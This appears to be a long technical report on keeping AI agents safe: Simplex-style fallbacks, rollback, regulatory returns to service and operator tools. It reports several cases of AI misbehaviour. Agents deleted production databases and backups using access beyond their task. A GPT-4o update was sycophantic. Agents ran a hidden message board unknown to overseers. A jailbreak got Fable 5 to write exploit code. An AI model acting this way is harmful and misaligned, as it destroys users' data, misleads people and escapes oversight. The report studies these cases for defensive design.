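Engineers disagree about whether filters are better than switching. Hobbs and colleagues favor filters because they act smoothly, whereas a switch can intervene abruptly. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, object that a filter can turn on and off repeatedly near the boundary, and that for some machines it must solve a difficult optimization problem in every control period. They chose Simplex for a small robot, where the decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most. The disagreement arises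 partly because the filter's calculation is easy for some machines' equations of motion and hard for others.

Jäger and colleagues warn that when the two controllers' commands are mixed, they can cancel out. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the averaged command steers straight into it.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of Simplex that doesn't need a verified fallback. At each step, an unverified planner proposes a sequence of commands that starts with the main controller's next command and ends somewhere the system can stay safely, such as parked at the side of the road. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If it is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If it isn't, or if the check takes too long, the module continues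 with the last sequence that passed. The system therefore always has a safe plan, provided that it started with one and that the simulation is accurate.

In one simulation, neural networks steered 15 F-16s across a circle. Two of the aircraft collided when the networks flew alone, but with the decision module, all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. A decision module could keep a system safe by rejecting every new plan, so the researchers also prove that a good enough main controller stays in charge if the planner finds a safe plan whenever one exists and the decision module accepts it.

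A fallback can also fail if the operating system beneath it crashes. In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017) deal with this by restarting the whole computer. A hardware timer triggers the restart if a small verified program stops resetting it. The computer then loads a clean copy of its software from memory that nothing can change while the system is running. The machine it controls keeps moving during the restart, so the restart has to finish before the next safety command is due. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 20 m during a one-second restart.

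Restarting an AI agent is less reliable. It can remove an instruction that an attacker planted in the agent's context, as long as the agent doesn't reread the file that contained it. But if the problem is in the model's weights, a clean copy has the same problem. Abdi and colleagues also assume that repeating an interrupted task does no harm, which is true of a braking command but not of a payment.

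### The Auto GCAS rescue

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed "two recover" three times. Around the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up. It recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

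Hobbs and colleagues treat Auto GCAS as a Simplex system whose main controller is a human pilot. Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery started now, and acts when that path comes too close to the terrain. The instructor recognized the danger in time, but had no way to control the student's aircraft. The aircraft had been falling by about 900 feet a second on average, so waiting another three seconds could have used up nearly all its remaining height.

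The fallback is a single maneuver, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots already knew from training. Deciding when to use it was harder. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Engineers concluded from the results that the system wouldn't be a nuisance if it waited until less than 1.5 seconds remained. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The requirements therefore put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions, and the system stays inactive during landing and aerial refueling. These choices leave gaps in its protection, but pilots wouldn't have accepted the system without them.

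### Why a halted system may not be safe

After an Auto GCAS recovery, the aircraft is still flying. A system can be unsafe even when it has stopped, as a rail disaster in Quebec showed.

On the evening of July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope about seven miles from the town of Lac-Mégantic. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, the engineer set seven hand brakes and left one locomotive running, which kept the air brakes under pressure. Holding the train with hand brakes alone would have taken at least 17, and possibly 26. The engineer tested the hand brakes with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the test gave a false result.

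The running locomotive then caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. With the engine off, nothing replaced the air that was leaking from the brakes. The train also had automatic brakes that respond to a drop in pressure, but the pressure fell by only about one pound per square inch each minute, too slowly to trigger them. Just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles per hour and derailed in the center of town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

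The parked train was in an admissible state, but it could stay in that state only while the engine ran. Shutting off the engine removed part of what was holding the train in place, even though doing so seemed to make the train safer.

An AI agent can do the same kind of job without anyone noticing. Suppose the cloud agent deletes old log files every hour to keep the database's disk from filling. If engineers halt the agent on Friday evening, nothing goes wrong until Sunday, when the disk fills and the website stops taking orders. The EU AI Act's stop requirement mentions a safe state, but Perez points out that legal instruments on stopping AI rarely specify what counts as one. A safe state for the cloud account would have to include something that keeps deleting the logs.

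### Do the same guarantees hold for language-model agents?

The Simplex proof assumes that engineers can measure the system's state, have a model of how it changes, and have verified a fallback, and that the switch to the fallback happens in time. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question how to adapt such methods to language-model agents, which fail through faulty reasoning and by not following protocols. Whether a system can be forced back into a safe state depends on the hazard, even within one cloud account.

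The budget meets the premises fairly well. The state is the money spent and committed, the model is mostly arithmetic, and the fallback can be a short script that shuts down servers. Delayed cost reports create the equivalent of a stopping distance. If the servers cost $500 an hour and reports arrive six hours late, the script has to act when the reports show $7,000, because actual spending may already be $10,000. If the agent can add servers during those six hours, the script has to act even earlier, as the decision module does for a car that might accelerate.

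#### Measuring the state

Other hazards depend on facts that are hard to observe. Suppose deleting a table is safe if its backup is good and disastrous if the backup is corrupt. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit that applies to any gate in this position:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the chance that the gate allows the deletion when the backup is corrupt, and β is the chance that it blocks the deletion when the backup is good. The third term, δ, measures how well the evidence separates the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

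If the gate checks only the backup's date, which is the same in both cases, δ is 0. A gate that allows 95% of the safe deletions must then also allow at least 95% of the disastrous ones. Suppose the company instead tests each backup by trying to restore it, and the test passes every good backup and catches 90% of the corrupt ones. That raises δ to 0.9, and a gate that relies on the test allows only 10% of the disastrous deletions.

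Without better evidence, the company has three ways to stay safe. It can rule out corrupt backups by design, allow only actions (such as archiving the table) that are safe whether or not the backup is corrupt, or switch to the fallback.

Engineers may also be unaware of part of a system's state. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's leaders didn't know about the agents' message board, so they couldn't have included it in a description of a safe state.

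#### Predicting what happens next

A safety margin works for a car because the car's state changes gradually. An agent can delete a database with one command, so its state can change almost completely in one step, and no margin is wide enough. The decision module therefore has to check each command before it runs.

To force a system back into a safe state, a fail-safe needs to predict what the command will do, which is as hard as it is for a shield. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures at design time, so testing alone can't establish that the agent is safe.

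Some researchers have kept the structure of Simplex but accepted a weaker guarantee. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a check on the changes that agents propose to cloud infrastructure, and says the check's judgment of what a change means remains probabilistic and depends on calibration. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that advise on industrial plants, an independent evaluator judges each proposed action. The paper explicitly disclaims the formal guarantees of a verified system.

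Retries further weaken a probabilistic check, as they do any gate that sometimes lets a forbidden request through. Wan and colleagues prove that repeated attempts within a step gain the agent nothing if the decision module works out the whole set of actions it will allow at that step, with an error rate that covers the entire set. The guarantee holds for any main controller, including a language model that knows how the gate works, provided the agent has no other way to act and the fallback is sound. A rule that skips the check when the agent reports high confidence would break the guarantee.

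Errors can still add up across steps. An error rate of 0.01% per step allows up to a 10% chance of failure over 1,000 steps. An exact calculation, as with the budget, removes this source of error. The remaining risk is that the information about the state is wrong or the original safety proof is flawed.

#### Finding a fallback

Engineers can build simple fallbacks for an agent, such as revoking its key, restricting it to reading, or handing its essential chores to a fixed script. These are much easier to verify than a model, but each works only from certain states. Once the agent has emailed customer records to a stranger, no fallback can make them private again, so every state after that email lies outside the recoverable set. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats valid format, permission and reversibility as independent guarantees, so a well-formed command that the agent is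 allowed to run may still be impossible to undo.

#### Switching in time

Software is easier to pause safely than a car, which keeps moving while its computer calculates a response. The program around an AI system can hold a deletion for an hour while somebody checks the backup, and the data will still be there.

But holding the agent's next command doesn't stop the processes it has already started. Delay matters as much for them as it does for the car, and the fallback has to stop them too.

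### Handing over to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5 has a partial version of this design. Its classifiers pass requests on sensitive subjects such as chemistry to a weaker model. Fable 5 corresponds to the main controller, the classifiers to the decision module and the weaker model to the fallback. As in Simplex, the fallback is less capable but can still give some help, so a student with a chemistry question gets an answer rather than a refusal.

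The arrangement lacks most of what the Simplex proof requires. The classifiers are learned filters, so when Anthropic blocked the bypass that led to the government's June order, the fix didn't guarantee that there were no others. The weaker model is probably less dangerous because it can do less, but that doesn't prove its answers are harmless.

There is also no recoverable set. Whether an answer leads to harm depends on what the user already knows and does next, which Anthropic can't measure. A user might split a dangerous project into questions that each look harmless. If the classifiers detect the pattern only at the fifth question, they can divert that question, but the user already has the first four answers.

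The cloud account could have a fallback much closer to the original design. An ordinary program with its own key would keep the current servers running and delete old logs. It couldn't buy servers, change settings or touch customer data. It would do the agent's job badly, but engineers could test everything it does.

### Conditions for a forced return

The company could rely on such a fallback for a particular hazard if it meets these conditions:

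- **A safe state that lasts.** Engineers have written down what the safe state is and what has to keep running to maintain it. They have left the account in that state for long enough to find slow problems, such as a filling disk.
- **Measurements that don't come from the agent.** The decision module reads spending, permissions and running jobs from the cloud provider. If a reading is missing or unclear, it switches.
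- **A fallback that works from the worst permitted state.** Engineers have tested it with a half-finished migration and the largest number of servers the agent can run, as well as on a quiet day.
- **An early enough trigger.** The threshold allows for the longest delay in the reports, the decision and the switch, and for the most damage the agent could do in that time.
- **No way around the switch.** The decision module meets the three conditions for a reference monitor, and the agent can't change the fallback or its key either. The switch also cuts off any scripts and other agents that the agent has started.
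- **A rule for handing control back.** The fallback stays in charge until a named person has found out why the switch happened.

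## What can be undone, and when may the system run again?

A fallback can keep a system safe from the moment it takes over, but it doesn't repair earlier damage. Engineers use a rollback for that, which restores software, data or model weights to a saved version. A rollback covers only what somebody saved, and the restored system may still have the fault that caused the damage.

### Four things to restore

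The surrounding program is usually the easiest part to restore, because developers keep old versions of their code. Reverting can still go wrong if the old version no longer fits the rest of the system, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

Data is harder because it keeps changing for legitimate reasons, so going back loses good changes along with bad ones.

A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so a saved copy doesn't go out of date. Often, though, only the developer has a copy. The owner of a cloud account can switch back to an earlier model only while the provider still offers it.

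Restoring a saved version of a system doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. A company can replace a leaked password, but it can't recall a sent email or a leaked home address. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run them on computers where the developer can't delete them.

Research on agents has mostly neglected rollback. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, or about 6%. Even that count includes three different kinds of mechanism, which revert a fact in the agent's memory, undo a half-finished task or reverse an outside effect such as a payment. Mechanisms for reversing outside effects were the rarest.

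### Snapshots, transactions and compensating actions

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. Restoring it erases every later change. If a company takes a snapshot every hour and a fault starts at a random time, the last clean snapshot is on average half an hour old by then, and it gets older until somebody notices the fault. If the company keeps each snapshot for a week and finds the fault after ten days, it has no clean ones left.

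A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. If the cloud agent moves a customer's record within one database system, a transaction can cover both the deletion and the new copy, so a halt between them leaves the old record in place. The database can cancel these changes because it controls both, but it can't cancel an email the agent has already sent.

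*Cordon* (2026) extends transactions to agents by holding outside effects in a queue while the agent works. The system then checks the task as a whole and either releases the effects or drops them. It can't roll back effects it has released. A queue also doesn't help when the agent needs a reply to continue, such as a booking confirmation number.

A compensating action offsets an earlier one, as a refund offsets a charge. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a long task split into a series of small transactions, each with its own compensating action. If step four fails, the system compensates for steps three, two and one. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies this method to AI agents.

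Compensation often leaves some effects in place. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of an agent booking a trip. The flight hold is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and the confirmation email can't be unsent. Even after compensation succeeds, the traveler has paid the fee and has an email about a canceled trip. Compensation can also fail, for example if the customer has closed the bank account. It also needs permissions, so if engineers stop an agent by revoking its key, another program with its own key has to issue the refunds.

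*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions in advance into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit authorization for the last group. This is a sensible use of people's limited attention, since an approver's mistake matters most when nobody can correct it later.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues for standard ways to undo what agents do, but acknowledges that nobody can undo a physical injury. It also warns that users may monitor their agents less carefully if they think they can reverse mistakes.

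### An incident from 14:00 to 16:00

Suppose the company asks the cloud agent to close inactive customer accounts. At 14:00 the agent misreads a date field and starts closing active ones. An engineer notices at 16:00 and revokes the agent's key, but by then it has deleted 2,000 customer records. The company backs up its database every hour on the hour, and customers place about 120 orders an hour.

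The backups from 15:00 and 16:00 contain the damage. The 14:00 backup may contain some of it, because making the copy took several minutes and the agent was already deleting records. The 13:00 backup is the last one that is certainly clean.

If engineers replace the live database with the 13:00 backup, they recover all 2,000 records but lose about 360 orders. The payment company has already charged customers for those orders, so its records will not match the restored database.

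It is better to load the backup into a separate database and copy back only the missing records. That keeps the orders and loses only the changes the 2,000 customers made to their records after 13:00. If the database keeps a log of every change, engineers may be able to recover those changes too. Before restoring anything, they should save the damaged database and the agent's logs, because a restore can overwrite the evidence of what went wrong.

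The agent did other things in those two hours, and the backups cover few of them.

| What the agent did | What the company can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the website's settings | Restore the saved settings | Two hours of errors for visitors |
| Deleted 2,000 customer records | Copy them from the 13:00 backup | Possible loss of changes made after 13:00 |
| Started ten servers at $5 an hour each | Shut them down | A bill of up to $100 |
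| Refunded 40 orders by mistake | Ask the customers to pay again | Losses from those who don't |
| Emailed 2,000 customers that their accounts were closed | Send a correction | Customers who have already gone elsewhere |
| Posted a database password in a public forum | Replace the password | Any data that someone copied with it |

People also have to choose which result to aim for. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats recovery as choosing both a safe state and how to reach it. Even with a backup, the company that issued the mistaken refunds would still have to choose between pursuing all 40 customers and accepting the loss to keep their goodwill.

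### Backups the agent can't delete

In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that mainly serves car rental businesses, in about nine seconds. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, guessing that the deletion would affect only staging.

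Railway, the company's hosting provider, gave its own version of events in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It said the agent found a key on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent used an older interface that deleted the volume at once. This also deleted the volume's backups, which then appeared to be unavailable.

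Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site in case of events such as hardware failure. It restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to PocketOS's founder. The disruption had lasted about 30 hours, so most of that time probably passed before the customer reached somebody who could help. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the older interface and to the backups. The delay will help only customers who notice a deletion within two days.

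If one key can delete both a database and its backups, one mistaken command can remove both. The company should keep backups in a separate account and keep that account's key off any machine the agent can use. In case the agent gains control of the backup program, that program should be able to add copies but not delete or overwrite them.

Prisma, which makes database software, lists one case in which an agent deleted a database along with its snapshots, and another in which an agent responded to a warning by deleting 87 tables. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes how, in July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data.

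In November, Claude deleted a year of a law professor's lecture notes while renumbering pages, according to *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* in Tom's Hardware. The professor recovered them through Dropbox, a file storage service. Cases like this show that such accidents can happen, but not how often, because nobody counts the agents that do the same work without one.

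### How well agents recover

When an agent's task stops partway, somebody has to work out which steps took effect. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this. In the main study, an agent sends a request, such as a $1,200 subscription renewal, and the server carries it out, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent can't tell from the error whether the customer has paid.

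Agents completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation was lost, they succeeded in only 46.7% of the trials where they had shown they could do the task. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an effect, such as a charge, in 53% of trials.

An idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognize a repeated request and ignore it, can prevent this. With these keys, success after a lost confirmation rose from 40% to 100% for the subscription renewal and from 65% to 100% for a wire transfer. But the servers supported them in only three of the 12 workflows, and in five of the others, every retry duplicated the effect.

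The main study used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, so its percentages are weak evidence about the best current agents. But Sah and colleagues found the same kind of gap with commercial models. A better model might check whether the payment went through before retrying, but only if the service offers a way to check.

An agent may have trouble finding out what protection a service offers. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) lists eight kinds of error in outside effects and, for each, the capability that would rule it out. The standard annotations in MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to tools, don't fully express any of these capabilities.

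Agents also seldom go back without being told to. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) steered agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard off course partway through a task and observed whether the agents returned to the earlier state. The researchers counted a recovery only if replaying the remaining steps then completed the task, because a screen can look right while a hidden file has changed.

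Explicitly telling a model to restore the earlier state raised the success rate more than tenfold, so the unprompted rate must have been below 10%. Agents were able to restore it but rarely did so unless told to. A poor attempt at recovery could also leave the agent worse off, which is a reason to use ordinary backups where they exist.

An agent's record of events also has to match the world. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) finds that removing a mistake from the agent's history is harmful if the mistake's effects remain. Suppose engineers return the cloud agent's context to 13:00 but can't reverse the refunds. The agent then has no record of the refunds and may issue them again.

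*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, and keeps information from the failed attempt for the agent to use. This works only where the environment allows snapshots. For other environments, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests that the system needs a record of the outside actions it has already released, because restoring a checkpoint can otherwise repeat them.

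### Going back to an earlier model

If an update makes a model behave badly, the developer can restore the previous version. This helps only if the previous version doesn't have the same fault, and it may have the fault even if nobody has reported it. If the fault appears in one task in 1,000, an earlier version that has it still has about an 82% chance of passing 200 test tasks without showing it. The developer therefore has to test the old version for the specific fault it found in the new one.

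On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI changed the system prompt on April 27 as a quick remedy and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI later said that its standard tests and a small trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, so the main evidence for the previous version was that people had used it without a comparable outcry.

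That was enough to justify the rollback, but the rollback removed only an unusually bad form of a fault that was already there. Two months before the update, *SycEval* (Fanous et al., 2025) had reported that three leading models, including GPT-4o, gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in about 15% of cases when a user objected. The rollback also couldn't reverse decisions that people had made on the model's advice.

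Reverting to an older model also has drawbacks. The older version lacks any security fixes made since, and it may not work with the current software around it. Any notes an agent keeps between sessions remain after the weights change, so the older model may act on mistakes the newer one recorded.

### Ordering a model's deletion

Regulators sometimes want a model deleted. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had also used faces from users' photos to develop facial recognition technology that it sold to other businesses.

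The FTC ordered Everalbum to delete the photos of deactivated users and any models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. Deleting only the photos would have left the company with models trained on them. Everalbum had to confirm the deletions in writing.

A regulator can't easily check such a statement. An inspector can confirm that a file is missing from a particular server, but an employee or customer may still have a copy that works just as well, and copying leaves no mark on the file. Access logs help only if they cover every place the weights have been. The company might also have used the model to train another, which could keep much of the first model's ability without containing any of the original file.

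A deletion order is still useful against a company that wants to stay in business, because selling a banned model would leave evidence, including invoices and customers who could act as witnesses. It is much weaker against someone who wants to use the model secretly.

### The return of the Boeing 737 MAX

Restoring a system and letting it run again are separate decisions. Perez found that none of the 40 documents he examined gives a complete account of what people must preserve after a stop or when operation may resume. Aviation has far more experience with deciding when operation may resume.

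The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down if a sensor showed it at too steep an angle to the airflow. On October 29, 2018, false readings from one sensor activated MCAS repeatedly, and a Lion Air flight crashed, killing 189 people. Nine days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required pilots to follow a revised emergency procedure but let the planes keep flying. A second crash, in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the plane three days later.

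The procedure had depended on pilots recognizing the problem and reacting in time. According to the FAA (2020), crews in both accidents could not manage the effects of the sensor failure. For the plane to return to service, the agency required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of this kind not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

The grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA identified seven safety issues and required a correction for each. MCAS now compares two sensors and ignores readings that differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It pushes the nose down only once per event, and the pilots can always counteract it with the control column. The review also found problems that had not caused the crashes, including wiring that broke the FAA's separation rules.

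The FAA judged the evidence, but Boeing produced much of it. The agency ran about 50 hours of its own flight or simulator tests and analyzed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's. It had also approved the original design, so it had a reputation to protect.

Outside reviewers partly made up for this. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists an advisory board with members from NASA and the US Air Force, none of whom had taken part in the original certification. Aviation authorities in other countries made their own assessments, and each decided when the plane could return.

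After the grounding ended, planes still had to meet conditions before they could fly. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) explains that existing US planes needed the corrections before their next flight, and that operators also had to complete pilot training and maintenance. FAA staff were to inspect each newly built plane individually.

### The return of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 came back online 19 days after the government's June order took it offline. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

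Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit, which supports its claim that other models had comparable abilities. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

On June 26, the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, a day before the worldwide release. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, so the order seems to have depended more on who the users were than on how well the safeguards worked.

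The government decided when the models could return. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the center's researchers found both extremely strong. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, and Anthropic's account includes none of the center's test results. Outsiders therefore have much less to check than they had with the 737 MAX. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce", which suggests a negotiated settlement more than a finding that the system met a standard.

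Some of the difference is reasonable. The crashes had killed 346 people, whereas nobody had shown that the Fable 5 bypass caused any harm. Boeing could also correct the design faults behind the accidents. Anthropic blocked one bypass technique, but thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to them. If regulators required proof that no bypass exists, they could never let a model return to service.

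They could instead ask how much a bypass helps an attacker. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on four factors: how much the bypass lets users do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily users can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. An agreed scale would have given both sides a way to argue about the Amazon report before the shutdown. But the companies drafting it sell the models it would apply to, so someone else should decide what score justifies a suspension and what evidence is enough to lift it.

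The cloud company can apply the same approach on a smaller scale. Its engineers should reproduce the date error on a copy of the 13:00 backup, correct it, and have somebody outside the team approve the restart. The agent could start by only proposing account closures, with an employee checking each one. If the first 600 are all correct, the company can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%, as long as later accounts resemble those it checked. Even at that rate, the agent could wrongly close about ten accounts in every 2,000, so the company should keep each closed account recoverable for a few months.

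## Do operators understand the tools they would have to use?

An operator with a working way to stop the system, a good backup and permission to use both can still make an incident worse by misjudging what one of them will do. Staff at the trading firm Knight Capital did this on August 1, 2012, when they went back to old software during an emergency.

### Knight Capital's rollback

Knight's order router took customers' orders for shares and sent smaller orders to the exchanges to fill them. It still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the filled shares and never retested Power Peg.

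In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's servers to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on August 1, flagged orders on that server started Power Peg, which kept buying and selling without detecting that it had already filled the orders.

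According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's router made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, presumably because the old version had run for years without trouble. The old code had been safe only because nobody was sending it flagged orders. New orders still carried the flag, so they now started Power Peg, a function in the old code, on those seven servers too.

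Staff also had poor information. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but staff didn't usually read such messages. The main monitoring screen didn't show each account's limits and fell behind when trading was heavy, so staff couldn't rely on it to check whether a fix had worked.

### Three tests

An operator understands a control tool well enough to rely on it if they can predict its effect, know when it won't work, and tell afterwards whether it has worked. They don't need to know how it works inside. Most drivers know that brakes slow the car and are less effective on ice, and they can feel whether the car is slowing, even if they know nothing about hydraulics.

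Revoking the cloud agent's key passes all three tests fairly easily. The provider rejects later requests made with that key. Revocation doesn't help if the agent has another key or if a script is already running with its own access. An engineer can check the result by sending a harmless request with the old key and looking in the provider's log for anything still active.

A check on a suspect system shouldn't depend on that system. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) describes how Stuxnet, a computer worm, reprogrammed industrial controllers to run motors outside their normal range of 807 to 1,210 Hz while operators saw readings that looked correct. At one point, the worm set a motor to 1,410 Hz and then to 2 Hz.

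Restoring a snapshot is also predictable for the saved data, but it's harder to know whether the restored version still works with the systems around it. Knight could have tested this by sending one of the day's flagged orders to a disconnected server running the old code. Power Peg would have started without trading any shares.

A learned monitor is less predictable. Engineers can test how often it misses dangerous actions, but they usually can't say which ones it will miss next. An operator can investigate an alert, but without one can't tell whether the monitor missed a dangerous action or there was none to detect.

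### Steering a model's activations

Activation steering changes a model's behavior without retraining it. As a model runs, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. To make the cloud agent more cautious, engineers could record its activations on pairs of cautious and reckless answers and average the differences. This gives a steering vector v, which the surrounding program adds at a chosen layer:

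h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's original activations and α is the strength. If α is too low, nothing changes, and if it is too high, the output turns to nonsense.

It's hard to choose a steering strength that works. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered answers with three small models and 150 target concepts, such as using emojis or taking on the persona of a caring peer. Between 11% and 23% of the answers showed the concept and still made sense, depending on the model and method. These averages include strengths that were far too low or too high, so an engineer who tuned the strength would do better. But the best strength varied a lot between concepts, and one method needed values over 20 times smaller on one model than on the other two. It was also hard to guess which concepts would work, as simple formatting, such as emojis,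 was harder to produce than a persona.

Steering can also push behavior the wrong way, and earlier research found that it did so on 30% to 50% of inputs. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a small part of the steering vector that lies along "sharp" directions, where a slight change causes large, erratic changes in output. When they tested this part alone in 36 combinations of model, task and layer, it pushed behavior the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs. The lowest rate is close to chance, but in a third of the combinations the rate was at least 95%.

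The proposed remedy is to subtract the sharp part, which typically makes up 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length. Even at 5%, the cleaned vector is about 97% (√0.95) as long as the original and points in almost the same direction. Yet it worked better than the original in all 25 tests on longer answers. Two nearly identical vectors can therefore behave quite differently, so an engineer can't judge one by looking at it. The tests used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and doing better than the original doesn't make the cleaned vector reliable.

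Engineers can partly predict where steering will work. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 kinds of behavior and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) explores a related idea and warns that steering can get worse when inputs change.

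Fan and colleagues also trained a monitor that uses the activations from the first few words of an answer to predict whether steering will fall short, succeed or go too far. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored about 0.80 for concepts it had seen in training and 0.72 for new ones. The monitor would let an operator catch many failures early, but it is weaker on new concepts, where the operator needs it most. It also checks only for the intended effect, and *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that steering one behavior makes a model misbehave more broadly.

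### Removing knowledge

Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge, such as how to make a toxin, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The main difficulty is telling whether it has worked. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that current tests can confirm that unlearning failed but can't certify that it succeeded. A model may refuse every test question and still give the answer when somebody words the question differently.

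Further training can bring the knowledge back as well. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), researchers trained models again on the material they were supposed to have forgotten. Models treated with three older methods recovered it quickly. A newer method held up better, but not as well as retraining a model without the material.

The side effects are also easy to miss. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) points out that standard evaluations measure what a model has kept using questions on subjects far from the one removed. A model that has unlearned toxins might therefore keep a high general score while giving worse advice on treating poisoning. *PreUnlearn* (2026) tries to estimate such damage before anyone changes the model, which would help with the first of the three tests.

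Steering and unlearning may still be worth using before release, when developers have time to test the result and can discard it. They are poor emergency tools because an operator can't quickly tell whether they have worked.

### Using simplicity to control complexity

Sha (2001) questions the common belief that writing several different versions of a program makes it more robust, and recommends "using simplicity to control complexity". This is the principle behind the Simplex design, in which a simple, verified controller takes over from a complicated one.

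The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's own, gives the reasoning. It assumes that complexity breeds bugs, that the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first, and that every budget is finite. A simple formula for reliability that fits these assumptions is

R = e^(−kCt/E),

where C is the program's complexity, E the effort spent on it, t the running time and k a constant.

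Suppose one version has kCt/E = 0.1, so it has about a 90% chance of running without failure. If the company splits the same budget among three versions, the exponent triples to 0.3, and each version's chance falls to 74%. With a majority vote, the chance that at least two work is 3(0.74)² − 2(0.74)³, or about 83%, which is worse than the 90% for a single version.

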